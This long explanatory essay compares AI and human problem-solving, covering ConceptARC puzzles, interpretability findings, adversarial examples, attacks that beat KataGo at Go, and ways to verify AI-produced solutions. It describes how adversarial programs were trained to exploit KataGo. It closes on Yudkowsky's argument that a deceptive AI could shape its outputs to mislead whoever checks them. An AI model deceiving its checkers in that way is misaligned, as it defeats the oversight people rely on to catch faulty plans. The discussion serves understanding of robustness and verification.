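In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and both a person and Claude wrote down that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary labels, and Gemini's answer for the new grid was wrong. In another puzzle, which asked for the colour in the middle, Claude wrote a rule about the second-smallest of the rarest numbers and happened to get the right answer. An apprentice might similarly choose joists by catalogue number because the stronger ones so far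 had higher numbers, a method that would work only until the supplier changed the numbering.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. People who saw tables of digits might also have noticed patterns in the digits, and nobody has tested this. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and the earlier experiment collected no rules for wrong grids. Sorting the rules also took judgement, and in a check on 192 of them, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

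As in the addition experiment, a model may also not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore useful evidence, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it, just as carrying the 1 gives 95 even though the model reached 95 another way.

Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When given the puzzles as pictures, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time, although 40% of its rules captured the intended idea. It often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, partly because it got the grid's size wrong.

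Those three models are now old. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, on the same 16 concepts, and used them to test several newer models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

The last two figures would be equal if a solver either knew the rule or didn't, and never slipped. The large gap could mean that the model often finds a rule that only partly works, as Gemini did, or that it makes slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A solver that always knew the right rule but got one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right on only about 35% of puzzles. Either way, an engineer could not assume that a model that handles one case correctly will handle the next nine. The strongest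 commercial models might do much better, but Mondorf and colleagues did not test them and did not compare the rules that models state.

The mistakes followed a pattern. Qwen3.5-27B did well when the rule depended on position, scoring 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but badly when it had to count things (33%) or decide whether they were the same (36%). Comparing these mistakes with people's mistakes on the same puzzles would help to show whether the model and people find the same things hard.

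### Do different systems arrive at the same concepts?

There is also a serious argument that models and people should come to share concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one learns from text and another from images, because both kinds of data come from the same world. They tested this by checking whether two models treat the same items as close neighbours. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with image models, but the agreement was still low, at most about 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1.

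Later work inside single models gives the idea some support. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal components for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages and led to a shared idea of largeness. The model then put that idea into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of these components between languages than a smaller model did. We'd expect this if the model had learned something about size, and not just which words tend to follow which.

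Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, with VARC, a very different system that has about 18 million adjustable numbers and learned only from their puzzles. For each system, they measured how often its internal representation of a puzzle was closer to that of another puzzle of the same type than to that of a puzzle of a different type. Guessing would give 50%. When they grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, the result was at best 73% for Qwen and 86% for VARC. When they grouped them by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside", it was only about 65% for Qwen and 71% for VARC.

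Both systems organised the puzzles mainly by the action performed on the objects, such as recolouring or moving them. People understand these actions, so they are human concepts, but they are not the ones the designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues note that they only observed these groupings and did not test whether changing a representation would change the answer.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem. If models agree because the world has a certain structure, then people, who live in the same world, should share many of their concepts. But models may also agree because they learned from much the same text or are built alike, and in that case their agreement is little evidence that they resemble people. Experiments that identify a human concept inside a model and then change it provide better evidence of resemblance.

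### Reasoning steps that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change to that list affects the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of numbers for each word in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is strong in the model's state, the model is ready to produce that word, even if it never does.

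They then gave a model an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the model's answer, but its pattern appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that needed one unstated step. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

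Opus 4.5 also worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The pattern for 21 peaked first, then the one for 42, then the one for 49, which is the order in which a schoolchild would reach those numbers.

Other processing didn't depend on these patterns. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify a text as positive or negative, but its score on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write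 out its steps, as if it were using the page to store what it could no longer hold internally, much as people use paper.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can reason through concepts a person would use. But the method starts from the words in the model's vocabulary, so it can't find a concept or quantity that has no name. The word patterns also account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's state. They matter, since changing them changes the answers, but they leave a great deal of processing that nobody has described in words.

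Swaps involving small numbers also worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside these patterns, or that its patterns for numbers don't match the ones their method finds. The first possibility would fit the addition experiment. A model could go from 21 to 42 to 49 as a child would, but do each sum by combining a rough size with a last digit. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different models.

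The researchers were also studying their own company's products. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, but one example can't confirm all the findings.

The paper's title refers to the theory that the human brain has a "global workspace", which makes a few pieces of information available for speech, planning and deliberate thought while everything else runs automatically. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, see close parallels in Claude but also list differences. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while the model has around 25 of these word patterns active at once, although many overlap and later analysis suggested about six separate ideas. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active. A transformer has no such loops while it is choosing a word, and can only go back over its thinking by reading what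 it has already written.

### How the three kinds of resemblance compare

Models now score about as well as people on some tests, but they can do so using different rules. Giving engineers and models the same design problems and comparing their mistakes would be more informative. None of these experiments did that, so they show little about whether a model would make the same mistakes as a tired engineer, such as misjudging a joist.

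Whether a model uses the same method as a person depends on how closely we look, as we would expect from Zangwill's objection to multiple realizability. A model may reach the same intermediate results as a person but compute each one in a way no person would. The intermediate results may be enough for an engineer who wants to check a calculation. She can check that 4 + 17 = 21 however the model added the numbers, provided that it reports the 21 and then uses it.

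The evidence for shared concepts is stronger but incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5's repair of a radio chip layout suggests it had some usable grasp of what a capacitor does. But the ConceptARC results show that a model can also rely on an incidental detail of how a problem is written, and that its answers may look just as good until the notation changes.

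## Do unfamiliar methods fail more outside tested conditions?

Gemini's rule for one ConceptARC puzzle fitted every example but depended on the numbers that stood for colours. An automated search can make a similar mistake in engineering if it relies on something that happened to be true while the evaluator was scoring its candidates. The design may then fail after a distribution shift, a difference between training or test conditions and the conditions of use. The way human engineers work guards against this, which is probably the best argument that an AI should resemble them.

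### Why engineers build in parts

To design a circuit like Thompson's on paper, an engineer would need equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon on the chip affects the others. Nobody can do this in practice. Instead, Thompson writes, engineers break the system into parts they can understand one at a time and restrict how the parts affect one another. They repeat this at higher levels, so that transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up processors.

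A clock is one of these restrictions. Suppose ten logic gates in a row take up to 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) each, so the last one settles within 50. The clock ticks every 100 nanoseconds, and nothing reads the result before the tick. If heat slows every gate by 20%, the last one settles within 60 nanoseconds and the circuit still gives the same answers. The engineer can also predict, without heating the chip, that errors could begin when the gates become more than twice as slow.

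Using a clock slows a circuit because the gates stand idle for half of every cycle. Thompson's search had no clock and avoided this delay, but the circuit's only measure of time was how quickly its own components reacted. That speed changes with temperature, which is why the output flickered when he warmed or cooled the chip.

The same circuit worked well at new frequencies, although the search had scored it on only two tones, 1 and 10 kilohertz. When Thompson tried others at the usual temperature, the output stayed at 5 volts above 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 volts below 1.6, as one would want from a tone detector. Nobody could have predicted either this result or the circuit's poor performance at new temperatures from its wiring diagram.

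### Patterns that predict labels but that people do not use

By 2019, researchers knew that changing a photo too slightly for people to see could make a good image classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued from experiments that these errors, which many regarded as glitches, arose because classifiers were using real patterns in the photos that people don't notice.

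They defined a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst change, δ, that the rules allow to each image:

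average of [ the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose a feature for the shape of the ears is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of photos. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an invisible change can shift it by at most 0.1, it still scores 0.7 under attack. A faint texture that agrees with the label on every photo has a usefulness of 1, but if an invisible change can shift it by 2, it scores −1 under attack and indicates the wrong animal every time. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours the texture.

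To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They gave every photo a wrong label, according to a fixed scheme in which, for example, all dogs might become cats. Then they altered each photo slightly, so that an existing classifier also gave it the wrong label. To a person, the result was a set of dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained on this set nevertheless labelled 43.7% of ordinary, unaltered test photos correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the figure was 63.3%. (Training on the original photos gave 95.3%.)

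The new network can't have learned this from ears and tails, because under the fixed scheme they pointed to the wrong label. It must have used faint patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also occur in real photos of cats. Ilyas and colleagues then did the reverse by building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier that had learned to resist such attacks. Ordinary training on that set produced a network that was also fairly resistant.

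This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies failures that don't involve such patterns and look more like blind spots in a particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. Its argument is that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

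But the experiment is enough to show the risk for engineering. Counting correct labels doesn't show whether a classifier uses ears or texture, and one that uses texture could fail if a new camera blurs the texture but leaves the ears intact.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

The board game Go is a fair test of whether such failures disappear once a system is good enough, because the best programs play far better than any human. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

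Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first version found a trick that made KataGo end the game early while behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The new version got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not react until it was about to lose the whole ring.

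This attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It loses to amateurs, who aren't fooled by the ring. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network.

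The table combines their results with those from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, which summarizes the later work. A program gets stronger as it searches more positions, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 positions per move.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring | 97% |
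| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | Original ring | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | New ring | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | New ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | New ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | New ring | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | New ring | 78% |

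In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring that differed in size, position and the stones inside. These differences are subtle to a person and hardly affect how difficult the ring is to defend against, but each new ring could defeat a program that had learned to handle earlier ones.

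An amateur can handle all these rings with the single idea that connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they make. The defended versions of KataGo behave as if they had learned about particular rings instead. That supports the argument for human concepts, but KataGo seems to lack a general rule, and general rules don't have to come from people. A short conventional program can also recognise a ring as one group and count the empty points beside it.

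Tseng and colleagues suggest that too little variety in training is another likely cause. A program that learns by playing against itself meets only opponents with its own habits and blind spots, so it may rarely see a dangerous ring. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Shin had said beforehand that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game but won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the last as a calm game in which he focused on territory and avoided fights. Yet KataGo has lost even games to a program that amateurs can beat.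 The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it's unclear whether the version Shin played still has the weakness.

### Teaching a network to group things as people do

A more direct test of the argument is to make a network more human-like and see whether it becomes more robust. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this with image-processing networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025.

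The researchers started with judgements from people who saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. They adjusted a large network so that it tended to make the same choices. It matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the maximum of about 66.7% that was possible given how often people disagreed with each other. The researchers then had this network judge many more sets of three photos and trained other networks to reproduce its judgements.

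Before this training, one network treated lizards as similar to plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. On sets of three involving broad categories, the networks' answers had matched people's 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The training raised this to between 66% and 69%.

Robustness improved as well. In one test, the networks learned categories from some subgroups and then had to recognise different subgroups, as if they had learned "dog" from terriers and were then tested on spaniels. Every network improved on every version of this test. They all improved on ImageNet-A too, a set of unaltered photos that models tend to get wrong, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the networks had to learn each category from a single labelled photo, results improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

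This is the best evidence here that human-like structure can cause robustness, because the researchers changed the structure and then measured the effect. The improvement was modest, though, and ImageNet-A doesn't test whether the networks would resist deliberate, invisible changes like those Ilyas and colleagues studied.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to engineering. "Lizard" is a human category, so a network that groups animals as people do has already learned part of what it is tested on. But the right layout for a radio chip depends on electromagnetism, and grouping shapes as people do may not help a network find it.

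Similarity to people can be a result of robustness as well as a cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained to resist attacks became sensitive to parts of an image that make more sense to people. Those networks had no human similarity judgements to copy. Training them to keep working while an attacker altered the image was enough to steer them away from some patterns that people don't use. This fits Simon's view that a shared task can produce a resemblance.

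### Human designs fail too

Building in parts doesn't prevent surprises, because a part that works in the conditions people designed it for can fail in others. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and one number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it.

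Sometimes parts also affect one another in ways the designers thought they had ruled out. Engineers treat the rows of cells in a memory chip as separate, but in 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits in one row by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. Thompson's unwired cells influenced their neighbours in a similar way, but his search made use of the effect, while the memory designers had hoped it was negligible.

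Human experts can also be brittle. In the first game against Shin, KataGo's second move was one that people rarely play. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about one point, but he told Son that it made a month of his preparation useless.

### Robustness through varied evaluation

If a search exploits conditions that stay constant during evaluation, engineers can vary those conditions. For example, suppose a sawmill will cut the joist from the first section to any whole number of millimetres, and a search looks for the shallowest joist that passes. For timber with the assumed stiffness of 10,000 newtons per square millimetre, the search returns a depth of 229 millimetres. A joist of that depth sags by 13.3 millimetres, just within the limit. If a delivery of timber is 10% less stiff, the same joist sags by 14.8 millimetres and fails.

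If the evaluator instead scores each depth by its worst result on timber with a stiffness of 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000, the search returns 238 millimetres. This depth includes a safety margin, although the search has no concept of one. But the margin covers only what the evaluator varied. At a stiffness of 8,000, the 238-millimetre joist sags by 14.8 millimetres and fails too.

Thompson's circuit gives some evidence for this approach, since it worked at all the temperatures that occurred while it was evolving. His plan to use several chips in varied conditions would extend the idea. He thought this could work but warned that it might not, because no experiment can include every combination of conditions.

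Variation seems to work less well when there are too many possible conditions to sample and an opponent can choose among them. Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to defend against any fixed attack, but new attackers still succeeded. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network that uses measurements to identify errors in a quantum computer. An attacking program found a weak point in the network's input. After the researchers retrained the network on such attacks, successful attacks at that point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. A freshly trained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The retraining also reduced accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

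Training against a wider range of attacks might help. In the nine-round defence of KataGo, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so finding attacks was the bottleneck. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an attacker before it can find situations that defeat a game-playing program. It also describes MAESTRO, which varies opponents and surroundings together during training. Neither method has yet produced a Go program that resists ring attacks.

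The important conditions for a product like an amplifier are often a few quantities with known limits, such as heat, supply voltage and manufacturing error, so an evaluator can test them fairly well. Software that strangers can attack is harder to test because, as happened with KataGo, an adversary can search for inputs that make it fail.

### Robust, or only predictable?

The argument for resemblance is that human-like structure makes designs more robust and makes their failures easier to predict. The second claim could be true even if the designs failed just as often.

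The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues' networks became more robust, and a clock protects a circuit from changes in temperature. But the clock works because it leaves spare time in every cycle, and a search can produce designs with spare time too if engineers require it. AlphaEvolve didn't design the way a human would, but it edited the code for Google's chip in a language that chip designers already used, so its design could keep the usual restrictions. A design can therefore have human-like structure without human-like reasoning from the system that produced it. The KataGo results fit the claim, but a lack of variety in training would explain them equally well.

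The second claim has better support. The engineer with the clocked circuit can calculate how much the gates can slow down before errors could begin. Within weeks, investigators traced the Ariane 5 failure to the conversion of a single number, and someone who had compared that line of code with the new rocket's flight path could have predicted the failure. By contrast, Thompson had to open the laboratory windows on a cold evening to learn how his circuit behaved at low temperatures. Tseng and colleagues had to train a new attacker each time to learn which ring would beat KataGo next.

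This support comes from individual cases. None of these experiments measured how often engineers correctly predicted the failures of conventional and evolved designs. Predictability also helps only if someone makes the prediction, which nobody did for Ariane 5. Still, an engineer who understands how the parts of a design interact can often work out how it will behave in untested conditions. Without that understanding, she has to test those conditions or keep the product out of them.

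## When is a solution easier to check than to find?

An engineer can sometimes check a design without understanding it or testing it in every condition it might meet. The simplest examples come from arithmetic. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check that they are right takes very little. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a genetic algorithm or a lucky guess.

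Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the same problem with two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference. Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability likewise matters less where checking is easy. If an AI found the right factors only once in a thousand attempts, its user could quickly discard the other 999 answers.

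### Certificates and the class NP

A certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure confirm it. For example, if a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, it can also report the factor 83, so its user can confirm the answer with one division. Without the factor, the user would have to trust the program or repeat its work.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here, "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The check must also reject every supposed certificate when the answer is "no".

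For example, an engineer may ask whether 200 components can go into the 200 positions on a circuit board with less than 3 metres of wire in total. There are more than 10³⁷⁴ arrangements, far too many to try. But if she is given an arrangement that works, she can confirm it by adding up the lengths of its wires.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch within the same kind of limit. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. By definition, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory doesn't show that engineering problems in general are easier to check than to solve.

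Proving that no layout meets the limit is also harder. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would work for every board that needs more than 3 metres of wire. So the engineer can confirm that a layout meets her limit, but usually can't confirm that it is the best possible. She can often accept that, since most specifications ask only for a design that is good enough.

### Checking a method by its coefficients

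The same approach can work for a whole method of calculation. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly in graphics, simulations and neural networks. To get the top left entry of the product of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, one multiplies the first row of A by the first column of B:

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

The other three entries work similarly, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, at the price of more additions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, use it as their running example. Four of its seven products go into the top left entry:

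ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

ρ₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

ρ₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

ρ₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

c₁₁ = ρ₅ + ρ₄ − ρ₂ + ρ₆

It is hard to see why anyone would choose these combinations. To check them, though, one only has to multiply out the brackets and count how often each pair of entries appears:

| Pair | From ρ₅ | From ρ₄ | From −ρ₂ | From ρ₆ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
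| a₁₂b₂₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁₁b₂₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂₂b₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a₂₂b₂₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂₂b₂₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two pairs that belong in c₁₁ each have a coefficient of 1, the other five cancel, and the remaining nine of the 16 possible pairs never appear. Checking the other three entries the same way brings the total to 64 coefficients. If all 64 are correct, the method is correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices, because two expressions with the same coefficients are equal for any numbers.

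In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which can include multiples of the square root of −1, using 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Dumas and colleagues note that someone else had announced a similar result earlier. The check is the same as for Strassen's method. The two matrices and their product have 16 entries each, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 terms, and a laptop can add up all of the roughly 200,000 terms in well under a second.

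Researchers routinely use programs to check matrix multiplication methods. *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) comes with a program that checks all 729 coefficients of a method for 3×3 matrices. The program then repeats the check in two simpler number systems. This is logically unnecessary, but it can catch mistakes in the program itself, such as a wrong sign.

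The path to a result can stay obscure, as it often did when Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in search mode. The search can even use unreliable arithmetic. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. A separate program then converted the result to exact fractions and replaced each logarithm with a conservative fraction, so that rounding couldn't make the limit look better than it was.

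Checking the coefficients confirms that a method computes the right product, but not that it is fast. Dumas and colleagues turned the 48-multiplication method into one that needs only fractions, and calculated that it takes roughly 10.84 × n^2.79 operations for matrices with n rows. The usual method takes about 2n³, so the new one needs fewer operations only above about 3,400 rows, assuming it is applied all the way down to single numbers. They reduced the 10.84 to 7 by changing how the method represents the matrices. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reports that 368 of the 1,072 non-zero coefficients in the original fractional version are not 1 or −1, so they need extra scaling, and presents alternatives. An engineer would still have to time any of these methods on a real computer and measure its rounding errors.

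### Freivalds' test

A method with perfect coefficients can still give wrong answers if the chip or program that runs it has a fault. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check an individual product. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B. The checker does the following:

1. She tosses a coin for each column and writes down 0 or 1, which gives a random list r.
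2. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by r and compares the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so she finds the error. She would also find it with (1, 1), but not with (0, 0) or (1, 0), so her chance of finding it is one half.

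The chance of catching an error is at least one half, whatever the error. If C is wrong, then D, the true product minus C, has at least one nonzero entry d. In D times r, the result for that entry's row is d times one coin toss, plus a total that depends only on the other tosses. Changing that one toss from 0 to 1 changes the result by d, so the result can't be zero both times. The two values are equally likely, and at least one of them exposes the error.

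If she repeats the test with k independent lists, a wrong product passes every test with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 repetitions take about 60 million steps, while multiplying the matrices again in the usual way takes about a billion.

These odds hold whatever kinds of mistake the supplier tends to make, because the randomness comes from the checker's own coin tosses. They hold even if the supplier wants to deceive her, provided he can't predict the tosses. If he knew r in advance, he could choose a wrong C that agreed with the true product on r. The nine-round defence of KataGo had no such guarantee, and new attackers still found ways to win.

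Where an answer came from starts to matter again when the check is weaker. Suppose an AI's answers are right 1% of the time and a check wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it passes 100 good ones and 99 bad ones, so an answer that passes is almost as likely to be wrong as right. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, only about one in 10,000 accepted answers from the same AI would be wrong.

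### Programs that justify each answer

In *Certifying algorithms* (2011), Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer argued that programs should routinely supply certificates. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with its answer, and a separate checker accepts the pair only if the certificate proves that the answer is right for that input. The checker should be simple enough for people to trust.

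One of their examples is testing whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. An engineer who wants to put a circuit on a single layer of metal faces this question. A drawing certifies a "yes". For a "no", the program can point to one of two small patterns in the network: five points that all connect to one another, or two groups of three points, with every point connected to all three in the other group. Neither pattern can be drawn flat without crossings, and Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar network contains at least one of them, perhaps with extra points along the connections. Mehlhorn and Näher had a practical reason to want such certificates, because an early version of their program had declared a planar network non-planar.

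Some certificates can show that no better answer exists. If a program reports that at most 900 litres of water a minute can reach a town, it can list a set of pipes that can carry a total of 900 litres a minute and whose closure would cut the town off. An engineer can check that list without knowing how the program found it.

A certifying program may contain bugs, but they can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer. This suits AI well, because people can check a system's answers without understanding how it works. The check requires a theorem, like Kuratowski's, that establishes what a valid certificate proves, and many engineering questions have no such theorem.

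### Where checking gets hard

One such question is whether any input makes a program fail. A single failing input is a certificate that the program is faulty, but no single passing input shows that it is correct. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. The coefficient check avoids this problem only because algebra reduces infinitely many cases to a few thousand.

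For programs in general, no such shortcut exists. It is easy to write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. An engineer can reject any program she can't follow, or require a proof with it. The supplier then has to do more work, and the engineer may have to turn down some good programs.

Another AI can help find faults. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire codebase with subtle bugs. If a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than she could have found it. But when the second model stops reporting bugs, she can't tell whether any remain.

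Easy checks often cover only part of what people want. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores her password safely or will cope with ten times as many users.

Some effects take years to appear. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, two properties they could check in a laboratory. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing. A busy bridge might carry 90 million lorries in 50 years, and a machine that flexes a sample weld ten times a second can apply that many loads in about 15 weeks. It is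 much harder to speed up 50 years of rust without changing how the metal rusts.

A check also can't make up for facts that the checker lacks. An engineer can carefully check the sums on a drawing of a bridge pier and still not know about a layer of soft clay beneath the river. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes stating both what each check supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't support. Passing a check supports the claim that a program or proof meets the stated constraints, but not that people can explain its mechanism or that a broad claim about the world is true. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on their choice of verifier.

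### A dispute about checking an AI's plans

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much these limits matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the most pessimistic. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers asking a very capable AI for a plan that would protect the world from other dangerous AIs. He argues that such a plan would work because the AI knew things people didn't, so people couldn't foresee all the plan's effects from their own knowledge. If they could, he says, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field.

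Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know. He adds that an AI capable of deception could choose its outputs to mislead whoever checks them.

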